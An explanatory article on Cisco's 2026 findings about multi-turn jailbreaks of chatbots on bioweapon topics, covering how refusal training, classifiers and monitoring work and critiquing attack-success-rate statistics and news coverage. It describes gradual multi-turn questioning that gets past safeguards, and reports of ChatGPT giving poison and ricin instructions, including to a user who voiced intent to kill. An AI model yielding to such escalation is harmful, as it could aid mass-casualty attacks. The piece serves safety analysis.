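# Reactions to Cisco's 2026 findings on chatbots and bioweapon information

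## How chatbots are kept from helping with biological weapons, and how this is tested

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. The developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) prohibit using their products to make weapons. They back this rule with safeguards, or guardrails, which are measures that keep a chatbot from giving harmful help.

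In July 2026 news outlets reported that researchers at Cisco, an American maker of networking and security equipment, had got all three chatbots past their biological safeguards within five turns, a turn being one message from the user and the reply to it. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) also cited attack success rates of 8% to 88%, but these came from a separate report on general safety that Cisco had published in May. Interpreting either result requires knowing how the safeguards work and what a test of them measures.

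### Dual-use knowledge and the growth of the concern

Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for weapons as well as for medicine or research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives the example of a user who asks about the key weaknesses of national plans against biological threats. A teacher or a health official has good reason to ask, but the same answer could inform an attacker. Research on dangerous pathogens also contributes to vaccine development. A developer that blocked its chatbot from discussing the subject at all would deny information to many honest users in order to hinder a few malicious ones.

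Developers accept part of that loss because the possible harm is so large. Soice, Rocha and colleagues pointed out in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) that the Covid-19 virus killed at least 20 million people, considerably more than a large nuclear device would kill in a major city. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI rejects the idea that a company could "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection is enough. But nobody can build a weapon from text alone, and some experts think the equipment, regulated materials and difficult laboratory work are still serious obstacles for novices. OpenAI agrees that these barriers exist but says they are not absolute.

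The paper by Soice and colleagues describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an early attempt to test whether chatbots would help an untrained person cause a pandemic. Three groups of three or four people without a scientific background had one hour with GPT-4 and several other chatbots, which answered most questions freely and occasionally warned against misuse. The researchers concluded that safety training had failed to keep harmful knowledge from the students, but that chatbots could not yet reliably take a non-expert through the whole process. They described the exercise as qualitative, without repeated prompts or detailed records, and no group worked without a chatbot for comparison. A follow-up in October 2023, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, examined models that anyone may download and proposed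 making developers liable for catastrophic misuse. By 2025, AI companies were taking their own precautions. Anthropic added protections when it released Claude 4 in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Google DeepMind took similar steps. All three companies acted because their own tests could not rule out that the new models would help someone create a biological weapon, according to an interim update of the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025).

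Models match or beat specialists on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at finding faults in virology laboratory protocols. It remains uncertain how much danger such scores indicate, because knowledge tests leave out most of the physical work.

### The layers of protection

Developers stack several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, a practice called defence-in-depth. If two layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, together they miss one in a hundred, provided that their failures are unrelated. A skilled attacker tries to make the layers fail together, and the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites research in which attacks built to break each layer could defeat several at once.

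The most thorough protection would be to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. Soice and colleagues estimated that removing under 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, from the training data would eliminate nearly all the risk. Some developers filter their training data. But the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, notes in its survey of biological safeguards that the same literature supports work on vaccines, and that a model can gain a dangerous capability by combining information that looks harmless. Protection therefore also depends heavily on controlling what a model does with the knowledge it has.

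**Training to refuse.** Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests in stages. They write examples of such requests with proper refusals and train the model to imitate them. Human raters then compare different answers to the same question, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it on the attacks that worked. The trained model often gives a partial answer instead of refusing completely. For dual-use questions, OpenAI trains its models to give the general public a high-level explanation but withhold step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory problems.

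A model trained in this way has little besides the conversation to go on, so it cannot check whether a user who mentions a vaccine project has one. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the training changes how the model responds but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. This is why jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer what its safeguards should block, are possible. Developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so defenses tend to lag behind attacks. Stricter training also causes over-refusal, where a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

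A **classifier** is a separate program that reads users' questions or the chatbot's answers and flags or blocks dangerous ones. The simplest classifiers look for keywords. More elaborate ones are language models that developers train to estimate the probability that a text contains harmful material. Anthropic trains its own on written rules about permitted and restricted content. Setting a lower probability as the cut-off for blocking stops more dangerous text, but also blocks more biologists with legitimate questions. When OpenAI's filters mark a response as unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, with a human reviewer where necessary.

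A classifier's advantage over refusal training is that it works independently of the model. If a user talks the model into answering, a classifier that checks answers can still block the response before the user sees it. But it judges only the text it is given, so it can miss a harmful project split into harmless-looking parts. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among the limits of classifiers, along with false alarms on scientific questions and a delay in every reply.

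Long conversations are hard for both refusal training and classifiers. A blunt single question reveals its purpose, but in a long conversation the purpose may be clear only from the questions taken together, and with dual-use knowledge each question may have a legitimate reason. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which concerns violence in general, likewise notes that one message can seem harmless while the pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. Someone reading the finished transcript can often tell where it was heading, but a safeguard has to decide at every turn without seeing later questions. If it stops the conversation early, it will also stop many students, and if it waits, the user will already have the earlier answers.

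Developers also monitor what an account does over time, because repeated probing for sensitive information can stand out even when no single question sets off a filter. Automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and at OpenAI trained staff then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. Monitoring covers more of a user's activity than the other safeguards do, but it is no better at revealing the user's intentions. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that it is difficult to define suspicious patterns without invading privacy or flagging ordinary research.

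*Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for companies that build software on its models, describes how OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly score high receives errors and a warning by email, and loses access if those requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. This is slow compared with a five-turn conversation, which can be over in minutes. OpenAI told Axios in 2025 that detection needed "near perfection" and that human monitoring had to find whatever the automated systems missed quickly enough to prevent the harm.

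**Bans and referral to the police.** If reviewers confirm a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, though this cannot undo answers the user has already received. Users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. For biological misuse, it does so only in egregious cases. The Next Web reported that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

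Companies also fix the weaknesses they find in their safeguards. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, describes how OpenAI monitors social media and runs special programmes to find and close them.

There is recent evidence that monitoring catches some of the people it should. Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases and stresses that no law required Anthropic to act. It is unclear how many cases monitoring misses, because a company can publish only what it has caught. This monitoring also does not cover models that people download and run on their own computers, where they can remove the refusal training.

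### How testers measure the safeguards

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. In a single-turn test, the tester sends one prompt and judges one answer. In a multi-turn test, the tester continues the conversation and adapts to the answers. This is closer to how a determined person would behave, and it tests the safeguards under the strain of a long conversation.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that the tester counts as having got past the safeguards. This rate depends heavily on whether an attempt means one try or several. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that sophisticated attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, which means feeding a model text designed to circumvent its safeguards. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 7% on each would produce that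 result, because the chance of failing all ten would be 0.93 multiplied by itself ten times, or roughly one half. The same model could therefore appear with 7% in one table and 50% in another. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the tries are not truly independent, but comparing rates from different tests can still mislead.

Test results also depend heavily on what counts as success. If a developer has trained its model to give a general explanation but leave out the steps, a strict tester may score that explanation as a failure of the safeguards, while a lenient tester may score it as the safeguards working as intended.

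Testers can attack either the base model, which they reach directly through a programming interface, or the deployed product, which is the consumer chatbot with its added filters and monitoring. The base model still has its refusal training but may lack the product's classifiers and account checks, so a successful attack on it does not prove that the same conversation would have worked in the app. The distinction is not absolute, because OpenAI also runs risk checks on requests through its programming interface.

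### A forbidden answer, an accurate answer and a useful one

A report that a chatbot gave out information on biological weapons may include any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model gave an answer its safeguards should have blocked, that the answer was accurate, or that the answer would help someone build a weapon.

A transcript and a rule about what the model should refuse are enough to tell whether it gave a forbidden answer. An attack success rate measures only how often attacks produce such answers.

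Checking a chatbot's answers for accuracy requires a biologist, because language models also state falsehoods with great confidence. OpenAI concedes that most expert red-teamers lack knowledge of biological risk and may be unable to judge how harmful an answer is, while most biologists have no practice in attacking models. It pairs the two for its most sophisticated tests. Specialists did read some of the ChatGPT conversations that preceded the bans, and The Next Web reports that they found the information dangerously accurate. Their assessment doesn't show whether answers that no specialist has read are accurate.

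Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other sources available. An accurate chatbot answer may give no uplift if an ordinary web search finds the same page or if the reader cannot carry out the work. To measure uplift, researchers give one group of people a chatbot and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. National laws and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons make it hard to test people on the real task, so researchers often substitute harmless procedures of similar difficulty. The findings that Bengio and colleagues review are mixed.

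In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the watchdog of the US Congress, tested chatbots on attack planning outside biology. They posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and sought plans for attacks with explosives or on the power grid. All four chatbots refused at first, but the investigators got past the refusals with known techniques and had a plan from each in under 12 hours, Radar Digital's *GAO* reported. Content was removed and accounts were suspended during or after the tests. The auditors checked the plans through research, visits and consultations with experts, and judged them broadly viable, without validating every step. They had less evidence of how much the chatbots helped. The information was not necessarily new, and the gain they described was a few hours in place of weeks or months of conventional research. They would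 have needed a second team doing the same work without a chatbot to measure that gain. Even if they had measured a saving in research time, someone making a biological weapon would still have to do the laboratory work.

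## What Cisco tested and published in May 2026

The range of 8% to 88% comes from *Proprietary Problems*, a report that Cisco published on 27 May 2026, two months before the news about biological weapons. Conley and Chang (2026) tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request once will keep refusing when the user persists. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. All were closed models, meaning that customers can use them through an online service but cannot download them.

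They argue that the best-known public safety tests, such as HarmBench with its 510 harmful behaviours, cannot answer this because they are single-turn. Cisco had already examined persistence in eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) found that multi-turn attacks on these models succeeded in 25.86% to 92.78% of cases, or 1.7 to 8.5 times as often as single prompts (Cisco says two to ten times).

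### Design of the two tests

In the single-turn test, each of the 15 models received 2,006 prompts, for a total of 30,090. Each prompt counted as either a successful attack or one the model withstood.

The multi-turn test, which used persistent, adaptive questioning, included 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. That averages about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation.

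Conley and Chang do not explain how one conversation can contain nearly five attacks. In the earlier study, the team pursued 96 harmful goals in five ways each, and the new figures would fit the same design if each "conversation" were one goal. An attack might also be a single exchange within a longer conversation. In both cases the published rate is per attack, so a user who made all five attempts could have a higher chance of succeeding at least once. For a model with a 25% rate, that chance would be about 76% if the attempts were independent, but still 25% if every attempt at the same goal had the same outcome.

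### Results by model

| Model | Developer | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | xAI | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | xAI | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 16.20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 13.53% |
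| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 13.36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 12.97% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 12.61% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 12.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 7.89% |

The 88% figure came from one configuration of an xAI model, and the 8% figure from an Amazon model. Neither is a result for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Most of the 15 rates were toward the low end of that range, with a median of 16.20% and 12 below 31%. Conley and Chang found no model that withstood every attack, and they regard even Amazon's 7.89% as a meaningful remaining risk.

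Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice because customers can switch its reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, the model works through intermediate steps before it replies. With this setting, the multi-turn rate was 44.83 percentage points lower, and the single-turn rate fell from 34.15% to 23.98%. This is the cleanest comparison in the report because the underlying model and the test stayed the same. However, it covers only one model, so reasoning may not protect others equally well. People who use a product built on Grok may not know which setting its maker chose, so Conley and Chang want developers to publish how such settings affect safety.

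The choice of model affected the success rate far more than the style of questioning did. Averaged over all models, the least effective of the five main styles succeeded in 20.04% of attacks and the most effective in 29.89%. Within each style, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

### Single prompts and persistent questioning compared

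Conley and Chang consider the gap between the single-turn and multi-turn rates their most important finding. For GPT-5.4 the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, and for Gemini 3 Pro from 18.10% to 73.35%. The Claude models had rates of 2.19% to 3.64% in the single-turn test and 11.16% to 16.20% in the multi-turn test. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same single-turn rate, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4.

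The rates for Amazon's models fell instead, from 63.61% to 28.87% for Nova Lite and from 34.05% to 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite. The tests must have differed in more than conversation length, such as in the requests, techniques or scoring, because a capable attacker who can continue a conversation should do at least as well as one limited to a single message. These differences may also account for part of the ninefold increase for GPT-5.4, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to persistence. Conley and Chang call their analysis comparative rather than causal.

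The report also cites work by Singhania and colleagues, who found models 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one. Cisco's finding that persistence helps attackers is therefore better supported than the size of the gap it reported for any one model.

In the blog post accompanying the report, Cisco also writes that the gap tended to be wider at companies whose public communications emphasise capability and narrower at those that emphasise safety. Cybersecurity Dive presented this as one of the most significant findings. It asked the five developers for comment and received no immediate response. The evidence for the claim is thin, because five companies are very few for a correlation, the post includes no measure of what a company emphasises, and it is unclear where Amazon's negative gaps would fit.

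### How precise the rates are

A different selection of attacks would have produced somewhat different rates. Conley and Chang estimate this uncertainty with a standard formula:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed success rate and n is the number of attacks. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so if researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true rate.

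For GPT-5.4, p is 0.2468 and n is about 466. Multiplying 0.2468 by 0.7532 gives 0.1859, and dividing by 466 gives 0.000399. The square root is 0.0200, which becomes 0.039 when multiplied by 1.96. The rate is 24.68% plus or minus 3.9 points, or roughly 21% to 29%. This is precise enough to separate GPT-5.4 from Gemini 3 Pro, whose rate is 49 points higher, but not to rank it against GPT-5.2, whose rate is 1.2 points lower.

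The real margin is probably wider, because the formula treats every attack as an independent trial, but attacks within the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, discuss the same problem in reading tests, where a model that has trouble with a passage tends to do badly on all the questions about it. In the extreme case, where all the attacks in a conversation have the same outcome, each model has only 97 independent results, and the margin for GPT-5.4 would be 8.6 points. This matters for close comparisons such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which are 5 points apart. With 466 independent attacks on each, the margin on that difference is 4.4 points, so Opus 4.6 looks slightly more vulnerable. With 97 results each, the margin is 9.6 points and the difference could easily be chance.

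The figures are much less reliable when Conley and Chang divide the attacks by subject as well as by model. Most combinations of model and category contain only five attacks, so one more success raises a model's rate by 20 percentage points. If attacks in a category succeed 20% of the time, there is still a 33% chance (0.8^5) that all five will fail and the model will appear perfectly safe.

When none of five attacks succeeds, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives for small samples, including the Wilson interval. For no successes in five, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 43%. For two successes it runs from 12% to 77%, and for five from 57% to 100%. Five attacks can therefore distinguish a model that always fails from one that never does, but little else. Conley and Chang acknowledge that their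 margins may understate the uncertainty, and advise readers to treat cells with few attacks as prompts for further testing.

Across all 15 models, most of the highlighted categories had 75 attacks each. The highest pooled rate was 61.33%, for murder. Its margin of error is still about 11 points. The lowest was 3.70%, for bomb threats, which had 54 attacks. The pooled rates average over models as different as Grok 4.1 Fast and Nova 2 Lite, so they don't show the rate for any one model.

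The report's text gives no success rate for biological weapons. Its overall rates combine many kinds of unwanted output, including the disclosure of a model's hidden instructions, which succeeded in 41.33% of pooled attacks. A successful attack of that kind counts as much toward a model's rate as one that produces advice on killing someone. The 8% to 88% range therefore does not measure the chance that a chatbot will help with a biological weapon. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an independent test that included biological misuse, found newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI much harder to break than those from Google and xAI.

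### Base models, hard prompts and unchecked scoring

Cisco tested base models, so its results for GPT-5.4 are not results for ChatGPT. Conley and Chang acknowledge this limit, but their report provides no way to estimate how many attacks the products' added safeguards would have stopped. Chang says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

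Even the base models may have had some filtering. Cisco also tests models without added guardrails for its public ranking, the LLM Security Leaderboard. In the post that introduced the leaderboard, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley note that some cloud providers apply filters that customers cannot switch off. If this also happened in the May tests, some models were filtered and others were not, and part of the difference between developers would reflect the service Cisco used to access their models.

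Cisco's team deliberately chose difficult prompts. The collection was broad but favoured prompts with high success rates, and it included especially challenging ones on sensitive subjects such as violence. This is sensible in a stress test, because easy prompts would reveal little about strong models. Because of this selection, 24.68% is not the share of ordinary harmful requests that GPT-5.4 would answer. Conley and Chang warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often such failures occur in real use.

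The most serious gap concerns the scoring. The report analyses successes and failures recorded at an earlier stage of Cisco's process, without rejudging the answers. It does not give the shares of the original scoring done by people and by software, or how often two judges agreed. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, both conducted the multi-turn attacks and decided whether they had worked. Chang and colleagues cautioned that their results might include false positives and false negatives. It is unclear whether Cisco used the same judge in 2026.

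A judge's mistakes may not cancel out. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of two models against which exactly half of all attacks succeed. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still report success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, if it tends to miss successes against the first and raise false alarms on the second. They also cite a real case in which researchers' automated judges often mistook a safe kind of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

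False alarms distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose that 5% of attacks on a model succeed, and that the judge recognises 90% of those successes but also wrongly counts 8% of the failures. The measured rate is then 0.90 × 5% plus 0.08 × 95%, or about 12%, which is close to what Cisco reports for several Claude and GPT models. These error rates are invented, and Conley and Chang publish none that would allow a real correction. Only a very inaccurate judge could account for the whole gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude, but the order of the models at the lower end of the table is much less certain.

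### Cisco's commercial position

Cisco sells a product, AI Defense, that is meant to address the weakness it reports. According to Cisco's data sheet, AI Defense tests customers' AI models for vulnerabilities and places guardrails around them while they run. In its blog post on the May findings, Cisco argues that if no base model is safe against persistent attackers, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". It also says the research is meant to inform products such as AI Defense. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) pointed out the same connection. The 2025 study was more direct. One of its listed purposes was to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions".

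Cisco gains from alarming results, and it chose the prompts and the scoring method. That does not make the figures wrong. Specialist security firms do much of the testing in their field, and Conley and Chang disclosed several weaknesses in their work. But the difficult prompts and unfiltered models they chose both tend to raise the rates, and readers have only Cisco's account of how it scored the answers. Outside researchers could settle much of the doubt by rescoring a sample of the conversations.

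Since the report appeared, Cisco has announced projects with two of the companies whose models it tested. On 9 November 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced that Anthropic's model would help AI Defense plan its test attacks on customers' systems. Chang co-wrote the May report. Customers choose the objective and the target, which must be a system they have permission to test, but they do not get open access to Claude Mythos. Two weeks later, Cisco (2026) and OpenAI launched Shirudo, an open-source project to protect running Linux systems while their operators prepare a permanent repair. These projects give Cisco a business interest in good relations with both companies when it tests their next models, but they are not evidence that the May report favoured either company, because both were announced months after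 it.

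## How the July 2026 news reports presented the findings

Trade publications covered Cisco's report in May 2026. News outlets from Norway to South Korea covered the subject after the Wall Street Journal published an investigation on 25 July. The details they took from it were mostly about questions users had asked ChatGPT, and several outlets left out Cisco's five-turn result.

### What the Journal reported about ChatGPT's users

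Pearl (2026) summarised the Journal's investigation for the technology site Gizmodo in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. The Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons after a summer 2025 upgrade of the chatbot. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons.

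ChatGPT answered some of these users patiently and in detail. OpenAI employees said that even a high-school biology student could follow some of the instructions, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate". The Journal attributed this judgment to unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the retellings do not name the specialists or give the standard they applied.

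It is unclear how many users received answers of this kind. 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다*, an article for South Korea's Electronic Times, points out that not everyone who asked got the same level of detail, and that the exact number is not public. "Hundreds" is therefore a count of people who asked, and only of those who came to somebody's attention. More people may have asked, and far fewer may have received dangerous help.

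이 writes that nobody has confirmed whether the users were preparing crimes or testing how the chatbot would react. At least one user mentioned wanting to harm family members. Pearl thinks the Journal "strongly implies" that these were real uses of ChatGPT rather than organised tests, but notes that the newspaper does not fully explain how the questions came to light.

The upgrade may not have caused the questions, although CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes it as "prompting a surge" in them. OpenAI began treating its models as highly capable in biology that same summer and added safeguards, so it may have noticed more of what users were already asking. A count of such questions from before the upgrade would help separate the two explanations, but none of the news reports includes one.

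OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities, which US law did not require.

The investigation also covered what OpenAI knew beforehand. By 2024, the company's internal tests had shown that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance, according to The Next Web. In 2025, employees predicted that the models could become able to meaningfully help someone with limited training in biology. OpenAI had therefore found the weakness in its own product before Cisco demonstrated it in 2026.

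### Cisco's five-turn result

The Next Web, citing the Journal, reported that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. The researchers gradually led each conversation towards the subject. Amy Chang, Cisco's head of AI threat and security research and a co-author of the May report, said no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

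Chang's comment is consistent with the May report, in which no model withstood every attack. It is also very general. Almost any safeguard will fail against somebody with unlimited time, so the practical question is how much persistence an attacker needs. Five turns is very little, which makes the result more worrying than the comment. But the published accounts lack most of the details a reader would need to interpret the result.

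The July news reports do not identify the model versions. "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "Gemini" are names for families of models, and in the May test the success rate for OpenAI's models ranged from about 12% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 25% for GPT-5.4. Digit.fyi, a technology news site, listed all 15 models by version when it covered the May report, but no such list accompanies the July result. The names suggest that Cisco used the consumer chatbots, but journalists often use the same names for the base models. If Cisco did test the consumer chatbots, the July result would fill a gap in the May report, which covered only base models.

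The number of attempts is also missing, and it could greatly change what the result means. Suppose one conversation in ten succeeds against each chatbot. A tester who held one conversation with each would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding against all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A tester who held 25 conversations with each would have a 93% chance of at least one success against a given chatbot (1 − 0.9^25), and about an 80% chance of succeeding against all three. Both could truthfully report getting past all three within five turns if their successful conversations were that short. The result shows that the safeguards can fail quickly, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

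The accounts also leave out how Cisco judged the answers. "Information about biological weapons" could mean anything from the history of government weapons programmes, which a developer's rules allow, to help with laboratory work. No outlet reports that a biologist read the answers Cisco obtained. The specialists who found some answers "deadly accurate" had read conversations between ChatGPT and its users, not the answers from Cisco's test. A reader who sees both in neighbouring paragraphs could easily think the specialists' verdict applies to the test.

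It is unclear whether Cisco published the result separately. The outlets that report it cite the Journal or unnamed foreign media, not a Cisco paper or blog post. Cisco may have run the test for the Journal, or it may have selected examples from the conversations it held for the May report. If it reused those conversations, the July news would not independently confirm the May findings. OpenAI's internal tests in 2024 support the findings better, because a different team obtained a similar result on one of the same products.

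### How a headline tied 88% to biological weapons

The headline of The Next Web's 27 July article says that no AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries and adds, "Attack success rates hit 88%." A reader will naturally conclude that 88% of attempts to get bioweapon information from some chatbot succeeded. The opening paragraph does not correct this. It gives the five-turn result and Chang's comment, then says that "the team" tested 15 models, with success rates of 8% to 88%, without mentioning that these rates come from a report published two months earlier.

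The 88% figure was the rate for one setting of xAI's Grok, which is not among the three chatbots the article names in its first sentence. SiliconANGLE had already attributed the figure correctly in May, giving the model's full name and setting.

The headline would still have been alarming if it had used the figure for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But no OpenAI or Anthropic model had a rate above 25%, so applying the Grok figure to ChatGPT and Claude overstates their rates several times over.

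Even the corrected figures would not be rates for biological weapons, because Conley and Chang combined attacks on many subjects, most of them with only five attacks per model. If biological weapons were one of the subjects with five attacks, they made up about 1% of the attacks on Grok. Grok's overall rate would differ by only about one percentage point between all five failing and all five succeeding, so the 88% figure doesn't show how often Grok helps with biological weapons.

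The headline's first sentence, "No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries", also combines two findings. The July result, obtained within five turns, was about biological weapons but covered three chatbots. The May report found that none of 15 models withstood every attack, but this finding concerned harmful requests in general. The headline's claim may well be true, and Chang's comment implies it, but neither published finding establishes it. An accurate headline would have been that Cisco obtained bioweapon information from three chatbots within five turns. It would have needed no percentage, because nobody has published one for that test.

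金融界's *三款主流AI，五轮诱导，可泄露生物武器危险信息* (2026), a Chinese retelling published on a financial news site on 28 July, avoided the mistake by leaving out the range. It follows nearly the same order as The Next Web's article, covering the five-turn result, Chang's comment, the hundreds of users and the internal tests of 2024. It cites unnamed "foreign media" by way of another Chinese site and never mentions the Journal, so readers could not trace the numbers to their source. It also leaves out Chang's name and puts the comment in quotation marks, although The Next Web had only paraphrased it. According to a note at the end, AI generated the article from third-party data.

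### Whether the chatbots gave out "recipes"

Vivek (2026) covered the findings for the consumer technology site Digital Trends in *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. The full headline describes the chatbots as "coughing up bioweapon recipes". A recipe is a complete set of instructions that a reader can follow to get the promised result. Cisco reportedly obtained "information about biological weapons", and no account describes it as complete or as tested for accuracy. The summary that accompanies the article is more careful, referring to persistent conversations that pushed chatbots past their biological safety barriers.

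The word "experts" in the headline may suggest biologists, but security researchers ran the test. They attack AI models for a living, so their success in five turns is weak evidence that it would be "easy" for other people.

The word "recipes" fits the conversations between ChatGPT and its users better, since some users got step-by-step instructions. In its headline, The Decoder distinguished between the "recipes" users asked for and the "step-by-step" guides some of them received. Even in these conversations, most of the questions were about poisons. Poisons and biological weapons overlap, because the international treaty on biological weapons also covers toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. But instructions for a toxin that could kill one person are very different from instructions for causing an epidemic, and a headline about "bioweapon recipes" suggests the second.

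The Norwegian technology site Digi.no published *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* ("AI chatbots are tricked into giving recipes for biological weapons", 2026), an article taken from the Danish magazine Ingeniøren. The headline refers to biological weapons, but one of the article's two concrete examples of dangerous requests concerns napalm, an incendiary weapon with no connection to biology. That example illustrates how a user might get round a safeguard. The other example concerns the toxin ricin.

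CybersecAsia, a security news site in Singapore, wrote that ChatGPT had given "detailed, workable answers". Specialists who read the answers had judged some of them accurate, but showing that they were workable would have required someone to carry them out, or at least check every step for omissions. No outlet reports that anyone did. The same article describes the answers as potentially usable for mass-casualty attacks, which is a much stronger claim than accuracy because an attack on that scale also requires production and delivery.

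### Details that changed in the retelling

News reports conflict on when a ChatGPT user who asked how to make ricin early in 2026 expressed a wish to kill. 김 (2026) opened *부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절*, a report for the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, with this exchange. 김 wrote that the user announced an intention to kill their parents with the ricin, and ChatGPT then explained the method in detail. 이 also places the threat alongside the question. Digi.no reported that ChatGPT gave the instructions first and the user expressed the wish to kill afterwards.

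Whether the threat came before or after the question, which the transcript would show, matters a great deal for judging the safeguards. If the threat came first, ChatGPT helped a person who had just declared a plan to commit murder. If it came afterwards, ChatGPT still answered a question about a banned poison, which its safeguards should have blocked, but it did so before the user revealed the plan. Part of the failure would then be in what happened next, since a threat against named relatives should prompt a human review of the conversation.

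The outlets also disagree about whether the police were told. The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not refer any of the incidents to the authorities, and most others agree. TechNews 科技新報's *AI 淪為恐攻幫兇？* (2026), from Taiwan, says OpenAI failed to report "most" cases, which implies that it reported a few. Захарова (2026), in *ChatGPT учил пользователей создавать биологическое оружие, пишет WSJ*, an article for the Russian state outlet Vesti, writes that the events did not alarm law enforcement, which suggests that the police knew and did nothing. By the other accounts, nobody had told the police, and the question for lawmakers is whether companies should have to report such incidents.

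Захарова also dates the first questions to February 2026, while the others date them to the summer of 2025. Захарова probably mistook the date of one example, the ricin exchange, for the start of the whole series, since 김 places that exchange in early 2026.

The reports tended to drop qualifications. The specialists had judged "some" of the answers to be deadly accurate, but TechNews 科技新報 and Захарова applied the verdict to ChatGPT's answers in general. The Next Web put "dangerously accurate" in quotation marks, whereas the sentence Pearl quotes from the Journal has "deadly accurate". The description of who could follow the instructions also grew broader, from a high-school biology student in The Decoder to an average pupil in Digi.no's article.

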